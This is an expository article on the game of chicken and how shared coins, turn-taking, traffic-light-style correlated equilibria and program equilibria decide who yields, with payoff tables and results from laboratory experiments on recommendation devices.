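# Shared coins and turn-taking as ways to decide who yields between agents that can read each other

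## The game of chicken and the need for a tie-breaker

In the game of chicken, two players each choose whether to yield or go straight. The name comes from a dare in which two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each player does best by going straight while the other yields, and both do worst if neither yields. Biologists study the same game as hawk-dove, a contest between two animals over a resource. Political scientists have used it to model crises between states, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, doubt that chicken fits the Cuban crisis. They argue that the United States preferred a Soviet withdrawal under blockade to an air strike on missiles that were already leaving, whereas a player in chicken prefers to go straight when the other yields.

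The game is hard because each player is tempted to hold out for the other to yield. Both want to avoid the crash, so somebody has to give way, but the rules of the game don't determine who. A coin toss, a habit of taking turns, or a traffic light can decide. Some players can also read each other's decision procedure before they act, such as computer programs with open source code or institutions with published bylaws. Reading helps each side check what the other will do, but it does not by itself settle who yields.

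### Two versions of the game

In the tables below the row player's payoff comes first.

| Game 1 | Other yields | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Go straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

| Game 2 | Other yields | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4, 4 | 2, 8 |
| Go straight | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

Game 1 comes from the game theorist Robert Aumann, who published it under the name "chicken" in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). In 1974 he had used the same four pairs of payoffs as the corners of a larger game with three actions for each player, which Forges and Ray (2024) reproduce in *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'*. Game 2 has the same payoffs as Game 1 for a crash and for yielding to a player who goes straight, but a higher payoff for winning and a lower one for mutual yielding.

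A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player could earn more by changing strategy alone. Each game has two that are easy to see: one player goes straight and the other yields, or the reverse. The player who yields earns 2 and would earn 0 by going straight. The player who goes straight would drop from 7 to 6 by yielding in Game 1, and from 8 to 4 in Game 2. Mutual yielding is not an equilibrium, because either player could earn more by going straight. Of the two equilibria, each player prefers the one in which the other yields. Aumann asked why a player should ever assume that the others will play their parts in an equilibrium, and he found the question especially perplexing when a game has several equilibria.

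A third equilibrium treats the players alike. It uses mixed strategies, in which each player chooses by a private random draw with fixed probabilities. Suppose the other player goes straight with probability *q*. In Game 1, yielding then earns 6(1 − *q*) + 2*q* on average and going straight earns 7(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* = 1/3. Neither action is then better than the other, so going straight with probability 1/3 is as good a reply as any, and two players who both do this are in equilibrium. In Game 2, setting 4(1 − *q*) + 2*q* equal to 8(1 − *q*) gives *q* = 2/3.

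| Both players randomise on their own | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each goes straight | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Both yield | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| Exactly one yields | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| Crash | 1/9 | 4/9 |
| Expected payoff for each | 4.67 | 2.67 |

Players are more aggressive in Game 2 because they have more to gain by going straight when the other yields. If *h* is the payoff for going straight against a player who yields, *l* for yielding to one who goes straight, *s* for mutual yielding and *t* for a crash, then each player goes straight with probability *q* = (*h* − *s*) / [(*h* − *s*) + (*l* − *t*)]. The temptation to go straight, *h* − *s*, is 1 in Game 1 and 4 in Game 2, while the loss from crashing instead of yielding, *l* − *t*, is 2 in both. In Game 2 the players therefore crash almost half the time, and each earns less on average than the 4 that mutual yielding would bring.

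This equilibrium matters because players reach it when they cannot tell their roles apart. According to *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015), it is also the only one of the three equilibria that passes the stability test biologists use for evolving populations.

A player's minimax payoff is the most that player can secure when the other tries to hold the payoff down. In both games it is 2, because the opponent's harshest option is to go straight for certain, and the best reply is to yield. No punishment can push the payoff below this for a player who sees it coming, since that player can always avoid the crash. When the same players meet repeatedly, a payoff one round later is multiplied by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, a payoff of 8 in the next round is worth 7.2 today. The closer the factor is to 1, the more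 a promised payoff in the next round can offset the temptation of a higher one now.

### When it pays to pick one yielder

A rule that always makes exactly one player yield, and that favours neither, gives each player half of *h* + *l* on average. Mutual yielding gives each *s*, so the rule is better if *h* + *l* exceeds 2*s*. In *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, Lau and Mui (2011) restrict their theory of turn-taking to games that meet this condition. Hutter (2020) points out in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* that other work on social dilemmas often assumes the opposite.

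Game 2 meets the condition because the players get 10 in total when one goes straight and the other yields, but only 8 when both yield. A fair way of picking who yields therefore gives each player 5 on average, nearly twice what they get by randomising separately. In Game 1 the corresponding totals are 9 and 12, so a fair coin that always picks one player to yield gives each player 4.5 on average. This is less than the 6 each gets from mutual yielding, and slightly less than the 4.67 from randomising separately, even though that figure includes the losses from crashes.

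Players of Game 2 need to agree on who goes straight, and once they have agreed, each does best to comply. Players of Game 1 would do best if both yielded, but they need something to enforce this, since each could gain one point by going straight while the other yields. A coin can still be useful in Game 1, but only if both players are sometimes assigned to yield.

### Programs as players

In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then chooses an action for the player. The payoffs are those of the underlying game. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave the idea its usual form in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), starting from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one, which makes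 it a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs.

The definition covers more than software. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022), which calls the field open-source game theory, gives the example of a company that reads another company's bylaws. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language model agents wrote programs for repeated games over several rounds of submission. They analysed the opposing code most in the first round and much less afterwards, apparently because they had begun to react to what the opponent had done before. A rule that depends on each side reading the other's code carefully may therefore get less checking in practice than the theory assumes.

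*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), the most recent formal treatment, adds two conditions. Any two permitted programs must finish running when they face each other, and the permitted programs must include the constant ones, which ignore their input and always take the same action. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, every Nash equilibrium in which the players do not randomise carries over to the program game. In chicken, "always go straight" against "always yield" is therefore a program equilibrium. Open source code adds equilibria, some of them much better for both players, but it does not remove the lopsided ones.

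Reading the other side's code can even be a handicap. Suppose a program predicts its opponent's move and makes the best reply, so it yields to an opponent that goes straight and goes straight against one that yields. A rival designer who can read this program submits one that always goes straight. The predicting program then yields every time and earns 2, while its rival earns 7 in Game 1 or 8 in Game 2. Brams described this as a trap for a perfect predictor in a 1983 book chapter, *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, and Brams and Kilgour count chicken among six two-by-two games that have it. Submitting a program that always goes straight is like tearing off the steering wheel in full view of the other driver. If both designers do this, both programs go straight and collide.

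Something similar happened when Hutter had learning agents play chicken repeatedly. Each got 30 if both yielded and −30 if they crashed; if only one yielded, it got 0 and the other got 40. The agents could predict each other's action, except that each had to act without a prediction at least one time in a thousand. Agents that ignored the other's learning settled into fixed roles, one always going straight and the other always yielding, with small differences in their starting parameters determining which did which. Agents that tried to steer the other's learning competed over the roles. One that looked a moderate distance ahead averaged 33 in the final game against a shorter-sighted agent, which got about 10. But an agent with an even longer horizon got nothing against the same short-sighted opponent, which got nearly 40. Under a cruder version of the learning rule, long horizons could leave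 both agents going straight, each expecting the other to give in. The same combination of transparency and foresight reliably led to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where, unlike in chicken, both players can agree on which outcome to aim for.

### Why identical programs need something to tell them apart

One natural remedy, having both designers submit the same fair program, cannot decide who yields if the program is deterministic. Each copy of the program *P* receives the text of *P* as its opponent's code. Both copies therefore run the same program on the same input and must take the same action, so either both yield or both crash. In Game 2 the best they can do is 4 each, although a fair rule could give them 5 each.

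This matters because identical programs are the simplest way to make an agreement between programs checkable. Tennenholtz showed this with a program for the prisoner's dilemma that compares the two source codes and cooperates only if they match exactly. A match confirms that both sides have adopted the same rule, which is enough in the prisoner's dilemma because both sides act alike in the outcome they both want. In Game 2, the rule has to make two matching programs act differently, so their inputs must differ.

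Private randomness is one thing that can make two copies of a program act differently. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, treat programs as deterministic and give them random numbers as input, with one sequence that all programs share and another that is private to each. If two copies cannot compare their private numbers, though, they can only randomise separately. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* works out what separate randomising can achieve when each agent assumes that the other, being in the same position, will choose the same probability. Such agents always yield if *h* + *l* is below 2*s*, and randomise if it is above. In Game 2 their best common choice is to go straight one time in six, which earns each an average of 4.17. That is still less than 5, and it is fragile because an agent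 could earn 6.67 by always going straight against an opponent who does so this rarely.

Shared randomness removes the risk of a crash, but a shared coin alone does not make identical programs act differently, because both receive the same result. An instruction such as "on heads, player 1 yields" works only if each copy can tell whether it is player 1. Tennenholtz therefore gives his programs a variable that holds the index of the player who submitted them, so two copies with the same text can play different roles. Everyday situations provide similar labels, such as who reached a narrow bridge first or who is coming from the right. A label alone is enough to prevent a crash, but if it never changes, the same player yields every time. The coin makes the arrangement fair by varying who yields.

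Two identical programs can use the history of play instead of labels to decide who yields. If one player went straight in the last round and the other yielded, the rule "whoever went straight last time now yields" gives them different instructions. The first round has no history, so in Lau and Mui's turn-taking strategy the players randomise separately until their actions differ, and then begin to alternate.

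### Three tests for a rule

A good rule for choosing who yields should meet three conditions. It should never produce a crash while both players follow it. It should give them equal expected shares, measured before any coin lands or over many turns. Neither player should be able to gain by defecting, which means departing from the rule while the other follows it. Lau and Mui list similar aims for turn-taking, which are to reach the alternating path, settle who gets the first good turn, and deter defection.

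None of the simple ways of playing chicken passes all three.

| Way of playing | No crashes | Equal expected shares | No gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One always goes straight, the other always yields | Yes | No: 7 and 2, or 8 and 2 | Yes |
| Both always yield | Yes | Yes | No: 6 becomes 7, or 4 becomes 8 |
| Each randomises separately at the equilibrium rate | No: 1/9 or 4/9 of the time | Yes | Yes |

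A fair coin tossed in the open does pass, provided that the players have labels and agree on what heads means. A player assigned to yield would fall from 2 to 0 by going straight, and a player assigned to go straight already has the best payoff in the table. But somebody has to toss the coin, both players have to trust the toss, and each has to know that the other will act on it. In Game 1, each player also gets 1.5 points less on average with the coin than with mutual yielding. Aumann's correlated equilibrium, in which a device gives each player a private recommendation, recovers part of that loss.

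## The traffic light: a signal that tells each driver what to do

Two drivers who reach a crossing at the same moment are playing chicken, and a traffic light settles who goes. In *Correlated Equilibria*, Roth (2025) assigns each driver a payoff of 1 for crossing while the other waits, 0 for waiting and −100 for a crash. If the drivers randomise separately at the equilibrium rate, each goes only one time in 101. Both then wait about 98% of the time, and each earns 0 on average because the rare crashes cancel out the gains from crossing. A light that shows green to one driver and red to the other, with each equally likely to get the green, gives each driver 0.5 on average and causes no crashes. Separate random draws cannot produce this pattern, because if each driver sometimes goes and the draws are independent, both will sometimes go at once.

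### Why a driver stops at a red light

A driver who sees red knows that the other driver sees green and will go. Going too would cause a crash, so stopping is better even where there are no police. A driver who sees green expects the other to wait, so going is better. Roth describes following the light as a best response, not just obedience. The same reasoning holds in Game 1 and Game 2.

This reasoning holds only if another driver is there and follows the light. On an empty road, a driver who runs a red light saves time without risking a collision, which is one reason for cameras and fines. If both drivers ignore the light, neither gains anything by watching it, because the other's behaviour doesn't depend on its colour. The light can help only if the drivers agree on what red and green mean.

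In some games, no signal of this kind works. Aumann describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. If a public coin picked one player to defect and the other to cooperate, each would average 3, which is better than mutual cooperation. But the player picked to cooperate would disobey, because defecting would give them 1 instead of 0. In chicken, by contrast, the player who loses the toss still prefers yielding to crashing.

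### Aumann's private signals

With an ordinary traffic light, each driver can work out what the other sees. Aumann proposed in 1974 that players could learn different things from the same random draw. According to Forges and Ray, he was mainly interested in random events whose probabilities people disagree about, such as horse races and elections. The term "correlated equilibrium" first appeared in a 1974 paper by Rosenthal.

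One of Aumann's examples from 1974 uses a device that draws A, B or C with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether the draw was A, and goes straight if it was. Player 2 learns only whether the draw was C, and goes straight if it was. Otherwise they yield, so both yield on B and they never crash. A player earns 7 for going straight while the other yields, 6 when both yield, and 2 for yielding while the other goes straight. These three outcomes are equally likely, so each player averages 5.

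In that example each player also had a third action, so the device had to keep each player's instruction secret from the other. Against an opponent who goes straight, the third action earns 3 and yielding earns only 2. But a player told to yield doesn't know whether the opponent is going straight or also yielding, and the two are equally likely. If the opponent is yielding, the third action earns 0 and yielding earns 6. Yielding therefore earns 4 on average, and the third action earns 1.5. If the device announced its draw to both players, a player told to yield to an opponent going straight would take the third action instead.

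Such a device is like a faulty traffic light. Utrecht University's *Expanding the solutions in game theory*, which reports work by the physicists Adriana Correia and Henk Stoof, describes a light whose green leaves a driver unsure whether the cross traffic has red. In Aumann's device, green is reliable but red is ambiguous, since a driver with red cannot tell whether the other has green or also red. Correia and Stoof found that even when drivers would not always follow such a light, following it some of the time can be stable.

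### The definition and the obedience conditions

Amir, Belkov and Evstigneev (2017), in *Correlated Equilibrium in a Nutshell*, explain the general definition with a mediator, an idea they credit to the game theorist John Harsanyi. The mediator draws a pair of actions at random, using probabilities that both players know, and tells each player only their own action, which they are free to disobey. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain on average by disobeying any recommendation while the other obeys. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (2005), published when Aumann shared the prize, notes that the concept can explain why negotiating parties may benefit from a mediator who speaks to them separately and sometimes gives them different information.

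Aumann's original definition allowed players to receive any kind of information about the random draw, such as that it was "not A". In 1987 he used a simpler version, in which each player learns only a recommended action, and showed that both versions allow the same probabilities over outcomes. If yielding is a player's best choice after each of several pieces of information, it is also the best choice for a player who knows only that one of them arrived. Studying mediators who send each player only a recommended action is therefore enough.

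Three probabilities are enough to describe a symmetric device for chicken. Let *m* be the probability that it recommends that both players yield, *w* the probability that it recommends that player 1 go straight and player 2 yield, and *c* the probability that it recommends that both go straight. By symmetry, the device also makes player 2 the sole winner with probability *w*, so *m* + 2*w* + *c* = 1. As before, the payoffs are *h* for winning, *l* for yielding to a winner, *s* when both yield and *t* for a crash.

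A player who hears "yield" knows that either both players heard it or the other player is to go straight. The relative weights of these two cases are *m* and *w*. Obeying is at least as good as disobeying if

*m*·*s* + *w*·*l* ≥ *m*·*h* + *w*·*t*, or equivalently *w*(*l* − *t*) ≥ *m*(*h* − *s*).

A player who hears "go straight" knows that either the other player is to yield or both are heading for a crash, with relative weights *w* and *c*. Obeying is at least as good if

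*w*·*h* + *c*·*t* ≥ *w*·*s* + *c*·*l*, or equivalently *w*(*h* − *s*) ≥ *c*(*l* − *t*).

These conditions depend only on the temptation to go straight, *h* − *s*, and the loss from crashing, *l* − *t*. Amir and colleagues use this to replace any two-action game with a simpler one that has the same correlated equilibria. In Game 1 the conditions are 2*w* ≥ *m* and *w* ≥ 2*c*. In Game 2, where the temptation is four times as large, they are *w* ≥ 2*m* and 2*w* ≥ *c*.

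Because the conditions are linear, the best device is routine to calculate, whereas Nash equilibria are harder to compute in general. *Correlated equilibrium*, a set of course notes, quotes the economist Roger Myerson as saying that most intelligent species on other planets would have discovered correlated equilibrium before Nash equilibrium.

### Game 1: secrecy is worth up to 0.75 points

If a device for Game 1 never causes a crash, each player earns 4.5 + 1.5*m* on average. A fair coin that always picks a winner gives each player an average of 4.5, and having both players yield more often raises that average. The obedience condition requires that *m* not exceed 2*w*. Since *m* + 2*w* = 1, the device can recommend yielding to both players at most half the time.

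The table shows a check of each recommendation. The third column gives the probability that the other player yields, as judged by a player who has just heard the recommendation.

| Device in Game 1 | Recommendation | Chance that the other yields | Payoff from obeying | Payoff from disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public fair coin (*m* = 0, *w* = 1/2) | Yield | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| | Go straight | 1 | 7 | 6 |
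| Three-way draw (*m* = 1/3, *w* = 1/3) | Yield | 1/2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| | Go straight | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Best symmetric device (*m* = 1/2, *w* = 1/4) | Yield | 2/3 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| | Go straight | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Both always yield (*m* = 1) | Yield | 1 | 6 | 7 |

Before receiving a recommendation, a player expects a payoff of 4.5 from the public coin, 5 from the three-way draw and 5.25 from the best symmetric device. If both players yielded, each would get 6, but either could do better by not yielding.

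A public signal could not achieve the 5 or the 5.25. Once both players have seen the same signal, they face ordinary chicken, and both will stick to their choices only if those choices form a Nash equilibrium. A public signal can therefore only determine which equilibrium they play. If both players are to get the same average payoff, each can get at most 4.67, which the players of Game 1 could get by randomising separately. Aumann makes the same point geometrically by noting that the payoff pair (5, 5) lies outside the region that mixtures of Nash equilibria can reach.

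The best device produces the same outcomes as separate randomising, in the same proportions, but without the crashes. At the equilibrium rate, players who randomise separately both yield 4/9 of the time, each wins alone 2/9 of the time, and they crash 1/9 of the time. Removing the crashes and scaling up the rest gives the device's probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. In both cases, a player who yields faces a 1/3 chance that the other is going straight, and that risk deters disobedience. With the device, a player who goes straight knows that the other is yielding, so they don't crash.

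A worse crash is a stronger deterrent, so the device can recommend mutual yielding more often. In the hawk-dove game in *Correlated equilibrium*, each player gets 2 if both yield and −10 if they crash. If only one yields, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. The device can recommend yielding to both players five times in six, which gives each about 1.92 on average. If a crash in Game 1 brought −10 instead of 0, the best device could recommend mutual yielding six times in seven, and the average payoff would rise from 5.25 to 5.79. The players do better in the more dangerous game as long as the device works and both follow it.

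The three-way draw can be the best device in other versions of chicken, though it is not in Game 1. *Solution concepts* (2026), lecture slides from UPC, a university in Barcelona, uses payoffs of 4 each when both players yield and 0 each in a crash. When only one player goes straight, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The temptation and the loss from crashing are then equal, and the three-way draw is optimal. It gives each player 3.33, compared with 3 from a fair traffic light and 2.5 from separate randomising. Unlike in Game 1, the public light is also better than no light.

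Under a weaker requirement, called coarse correlated equilibrium, players accept or reject the device before they hear any recommendation. Forges and Ray point out that this allows nothing new when each player has only two actions. In chicken, a player who rejects the device and always goes straight changes the outcome only when the recommendation would have been to yield, and the obedience condition already makes that comparison.

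Unequal devices cannot raise the two players' total above 10.5 either. If one did, a coin could first decide which player takes which role in it. The players would still obey, the total would stay the same, and their expected shares would be equal. The result would be a symmetric device that gives each player more than 5.25, which is impossible.

### Game 2: nothing to gain from secrecy

In Game 2 the public fair coin gives each player 5 on average, and neither gains by disobeying it. No symmetric device can do better, because the two players' payoffs never total more than 10, and they always total 10 when both follow the coin.

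Telling both players to yield with probability *m* would lower the average payoff to 5 − *m*, assuming the device never causes a crash. The players would also often disobey. Under the three-way draw, a player told to yield has an even chance of facing a player who yields. Obeying then brings an average of (4 + 2)/2 = 3, and disobeying brings (8 + 0)/2 = 4. Without crashes, the highest *m* at which players would still obey is 1/5, which gives each of them an average of 4.8.

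| Way of choosing, with equal expected shares | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate randomising | 4.67 | 2.67 |
| Public fair coin | 4.5 | 5 |
| Three-way draw with private recommendations | 5 | Players disobey |
| Best symmetric device | 5.25 | 5 (the public coin) |
| Both always yield | 6, but not self-enforcing | 4, and not self-enforcing |

### Signals that are unfair or wasteful

The obedience conditions guarantee only that neither player gains by disobeying alone, so a device can satisfy them and still be unfair. A light that shows green to player 1 nine times out of ten gives player 1 an average of 6.5 in Game 1 and player 2 only 2.5. In Game 2 the averages are 7.4 and 2.6. Player 2 still obeys every red light, because running it would mean a crash. Even a light that is always green for the same driver is a correlated equilibrium. More generally, *The Existence of the Nash Equilibrium*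 (Ozdaglar and Davé, 2005) states that every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and so is every mixture of Nash equilibria, whatever the weights.

A device can also be wasteful. Amir and colleagues map all the symmetric correlated equilibria of Game 1 and find that they fill a four-sided region. Three of its corners are the public coin, the best symmetric device and separate randomising. At the fourth, the device tells both players to go straight one time in five, causing a crash, and picks each player as sole winner two times in five. A player told to go straight then has a 2/3 chance of facing a player who yields. Obeying and disobeying both bring 4.67 on average, so the player has no reason to disobey. A player told to yield knows that the other is going straight, and so does better by obeying. Each player earns only 3.6 on average, less than they would get by randomising separately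 without a device. In Game 2, the players would even accept a device that made them crash half the time.

A rule can be stable without being good. Two players may keep following a bad signal indefinitely because neither can do better by ignoring it alone. To get rid of it, they have to switch to a better one together.

### What the players have to believe

Aumann proved in 1987 that players can reach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator. Suppose they start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have since learned, and it is common knowledge that each maximises expected payoff. Common knowledge means that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. The pattern of their actions is then always a correlated equilibrium, whatever information they have. Each player chooses the best action given what they know, without needing to toss a coin, and the actions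 look random only to someone who lacks that information. In Game 1, therefore, no combination of hints, customs and private signals can bring two such players more than 10.5 in total.

The assumption of shared starting probabilities is the most debatable part of the theorem. Aumann defends it by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Without this assumption, the players' beliefs need not be compatible, so almost any outcome is possible. He notes that in any two-person game where no action is weakly dominated, each player can then expect nearly the highest payoff in the game.

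A driver who suspects that a public coin is rigged may resent it, but will still yield after losing the toss, because going straight would then mean a certain crash. With private recommendations, whether a player obeys depends on the probabilities. In Game 1, a player who hears "yield" obeys only if the chance that the other is going straight is at least 1/3. Suppose a player believes that the three-way draw recommends mutual yielding 60% of the time and picks each player as the winner only 20% of the time. That player would put the chance at 1/4 and go straight. Players who use private recommendations therefore need to trust the mediator to use the stated probabilities as well as to keep the recommendations private. If they have no such mediator, they need a protocol to replace it.

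### What happens when players can see each other's recommendations

Transparency removes the gain from private recommendations. Suppose the players of Game 1 use the best symmetric device and player 1 can see both recommendations. When both are "yield", player 1 goes straight and earns 7 instead of 6. Player 2 still does best to obey, because player 1 now always goes straight when player 2 hears "yield". The device now works like a shared coin that favours player 1 three times out of four. Player 1's average rises from 5.25 to 5.75, while player 2's falls from 5.25 to 3.25.

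If both players can see both recommendations, they have to play chicken without a tie-breaker whenever the device recommends that both yield, which is half the time. If their payoffs are equal, the most they can then average by randomising separately is 4.67 each. In the other half of cases, the device picks a winner and they average 4.5. Their overall average is about 4.58, less than they would have had without the device. If both went straight whenever they saw two yields, they would crash half the time and average 2.25.

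Even a small leak can do damage under the best symmetric device. A player who hears "yield" is exactly indifferent between the two actions, so the slightest evidence that the other also heard "yield" makes going straight the better choice. The three-way draw gives an average payoff a quarter of a point lower, but it tolerates fairly poor secrecy. Suppose that a player gets a reading of the other's recommendation that is right with probability *r*, whatever the recommendation was. A player who hears "yield" and reads that the other heard it too will believe that reading with probability *r*, and will keep obeying as long as *r* is no more than 2/3.

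Players of Game 2 don't face this problem. Their best device is a public coin, so there is no secret to leak.

### Readable code and readable inputs

Agents that can read each other's source code may not see each other's recommendations. Suppose a program receives a recommendation when it runs and always follows it. Anyone who reads the code can confirm that the program will obey, which helps because each player's reason for obeying depends on the other's obedience. But the recommendation isn't in the code, so a rival who runs a copy of the program can see what it would do on each input, but not which input it will get.

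In Aumann's model, each player knows which events the other can tell apart, but not which signal the other has received. An agent's readable code corresponds to what a player can tell apart, and its run-time input corresponds to the signal. Agents can therefore read each other's code and still receive private recommendations, as long as their inputs stay hidden.

Several design mistakes could expose one program's recommendation to the other. If the mediator sends its recommendations before the players submit their programs, a designer who receives "yield" might submit a program that always yields, and its source code would then reveal the recommendation. The mediator should therefore send recommendations only after both programs are fixed. It must also send each program only its own recommendation, not the random number behind it, because a program that knew the number and the device's rule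 could calculate both recommendations. For the same reason, a sequence of random numbers that both programs can read works only as a public signal. A recommendation would also be exposed if it were stored in logs or shared memory that the other program can inspect.

The timing of a public coin toss can matter too. Forges and Ray retell an example by Myerson in which player 1 first decides whether to play. Staying out gives both players 3. If player 1 enters, the two must coordinate on one of two outcomes, each worth 7 to one player and 2 to the other, or they both get nothing. A fair coin tossed after player 1 has entered gives each an average of 4.5, so entering is worthwhile. If player 1 could see the result before deciding, player 1 would enter only after winning the toss, and player 2 would never get more than 3.

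All these results assume that a player who disobeys a recommendation does not change what the other player does. This is roughly true of drivers at a crossing, but whether people in that position follow such recommendations is a question for experiments. Programs that read each other's code, however, can react to a disobedient program before choosing an action. In Game 1, they can therefore sustain mutual yielding, which gives each 6 points, without secret recommendations.

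## Laboratory tests of signals that recommend who yields

Economists have tested these devices by paying people to play chicken while a computer recommends a move to each player. In the game used in Duffy and Feltovich's *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (2010), players get 7 points each if both yield and nothing if they crash. If only one yields, that player gets 3 and the other gets 9. As in Game 1, the players' total is highest when both yield, but they still average more when a public coin decides who yields (6 points each) than when they randomise separately (5.4).

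The subjects were 192 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Each played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, and partners changed from round to round so that nobody could build a reputation. The instructions gave the exact probabilities behind the recommendations and stated that following the recommendations was optional. A quiz checked that subjects understood this. After each round, both players saw both recommendations and both choices. Each subject received $1 per point for two randomly chosen rounds, plus $5 for turning up.

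Each subject faced one of four devices.

| Device (name in the experiment) | Both yield | Exactly one yields | Both go straight | Average payoff if followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss ("Nash") | 0 | 100% | 0 | 6 |
| Three-way draw ("good") | 33% | 67% | 0 | 6.33 |
| Wasteful device ("bad") | 0 | 80% | 20% | 4.8 |
| Over-generous device ("very good") | 80% | 20% | 0 | 6.8 |

The coin toss was in effect public, because each player could work out the other's recommendation. The over-generous device is the only one of the four that is not a correlated equilibrium. When it tells a player to yield, that player knows there is an eight-in-nine chance that the other was also told to yield. If the other obeys, going straight earns 8 points on average and yielding earns 6.56.

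### Which recommendations people followed

Without recommendations, the subjects as a group played much as theory predicts for players who randomise separately. Pairs crashed 15.9% of the time and both players yielded 34.3% of the time, against predictions of 16% and 36%. In nine of the sixteen sessions, however, play leaned towards one of the lopsided equilibria, with either the row players or the column players yielding more often.

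The next table shows the results with recommendations. A player who ignores the device will still match its recommendation about half the time, so the third column gives the rate that would result if players randomised separately.

| Device | Recommendations followed | Rate expected by chance | Crashes | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15.9% | 5.39 |
| Three-way draw | 73.3% | 53.1% | 14.0% | 5.44 |
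| Coin toss | 67.2% | 50.0% | 11.3% | 5.65 |
| Over-generous device | 59.9% | 58.0% | 16.9% | 5.35 |
| Wasteful device | 54.1% | 48.3% | 19.2% | 5.18 |

Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people typically follow recommendations only if these form a correlated equilibrium and pay better than the available Nash equilibria. The over-generous device's recommendations don't form a correlated equilibrium, and subjects followed them only 50.8% of the time in the last five rounds. This suggests that subjects weren't following recommendations just to please the experimenters or because the promised payoff was high.

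The wasteful device meets the first condition but fails the second. Subjects followed it only slightly more often than chance, and so many disobeyed that obeying no longer earned noticeably more points than disobeying. The evidence for the second condition comes only from this device, though, and its low payoff may not be the only reason people ignored it. A player whom it told to "go straight" faced a 2/3 chance that the other would yield, and a referee suggested that such fractions are harder to work with than the even chances of the three-way draw. Players also had little reason to obey that recommendation, since going straight was worth 6 points on average and yielding was worth 5.67.

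Even the two successful devices raised the players' payoffs little. The average payoff rose by 0.26 points with the coin toss compared with play without a device, though it would have risen by 0.61 if everyone had followed the toss. With the three-way draw it rose by 0.06 out of a possible 0.95. Neither gain was statistically significant. Each player followed about 73% of recommendations, so there were many rounds in which at least one member of a pair did not. Under the three-way draw, both followed them only 53% of the time. In theory, keeping the recommendations private makes the three-way draw worth a third of a point more than the coin, but in the laboratory players earned more with the coin.

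### Public and private recommendations compared

In *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024) chose payoffs under which the public coin and the three-way draw both bring each player 14 on average. Players get 14 each if both yield, 17 and 11 if only one does, and 2 each in a crash. The total is 28 whether one player yields or both do, so the game lies on the border between the types of Game 1 and Game 2, and no correlated equilibrium has a higher total. At the University of York, 96 subjects played 20 rounds with changing partners, half of them with each device.

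| Recommendation | Average cost of disobeying if the other obeys | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| Public device: yield | 9 | 87.7% |
| Public device: go straight | 3 | 69.2% |
| Private device: yield | 3 | 75.4% |
| Private device: go straight | 3 | 65.2% |

The devices differed most clearly in how often people yielded when asked to, which Bone and colleagues attribute to the points lost by disobeying. If the other player obeys, disobeying "yield" under the public device reduces the payoff from 11 points to 2. Under the private device, it gives an equal chance of 17 points or 2, an average loss of only 3 points. The devices did not differ significantly in how often people followed "go straight" or in overall obedience.

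With both devices, subjects followed "yield" more often than "go straight", possibly because yielding looks safe. It earns 11 or 14 points, while going straight earns 2 or 17. Bone and colleagues also suggest that some players dislike unequal payoffs and yield when told to go straight, hoping for 14 each.

The subjects' earnings suggest that partial obedience was costly. At 3 pence a point, they made an average of £7.82 with the public device and £7.50 with the private one, or about 13.0 and 12.5 points a round. Every outcome except a crash averages 14 points per player, so these figures imply that about 8% of rounds ended in a crash with the public device and 12.5% with the private one. Players who randomised separately at the equilibrium rate would crash in only 6.25% of rounds and average 13.25 points. The experiment had no treatment without a device, so it doesn't show whether real players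 would have done that well. But partial obedience can raise the risk of a crash, because a player who disobeys "yield" is likely to meet someone who is obeying "go straight".

### Resentment at losing

An even chance of winning may not satisfy a player who has just lost. The economist Thomas Schelling remarked in 1960 that the white line down the middle of a road could be far off-center before the driver with less room gained anything by ignoring it. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, tested how much inequality people would accept. In their six games, a fair random device picked which player should receive the larger of two payoffs. If the players failed to coordinate, both got nothing. The larger payoff ranged from 7 to 13 points and the smaller from 1 to 7.

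Players almost always followed a recommendation that favoured them. They disobeyed unfavourable ones more often as the gap between the payoffs grew, or as the smaller payoff, which they gave up by disobeying, shrank. Some players preferred that both get zero rather than get a small payoff themselves while the other got a large one. In Game 2, the loser of the toss gives up only 2 points by disobeying and takes 8 away from the winner, so a loser who cares about relative payoffs might disobey.

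### The wording of the signal

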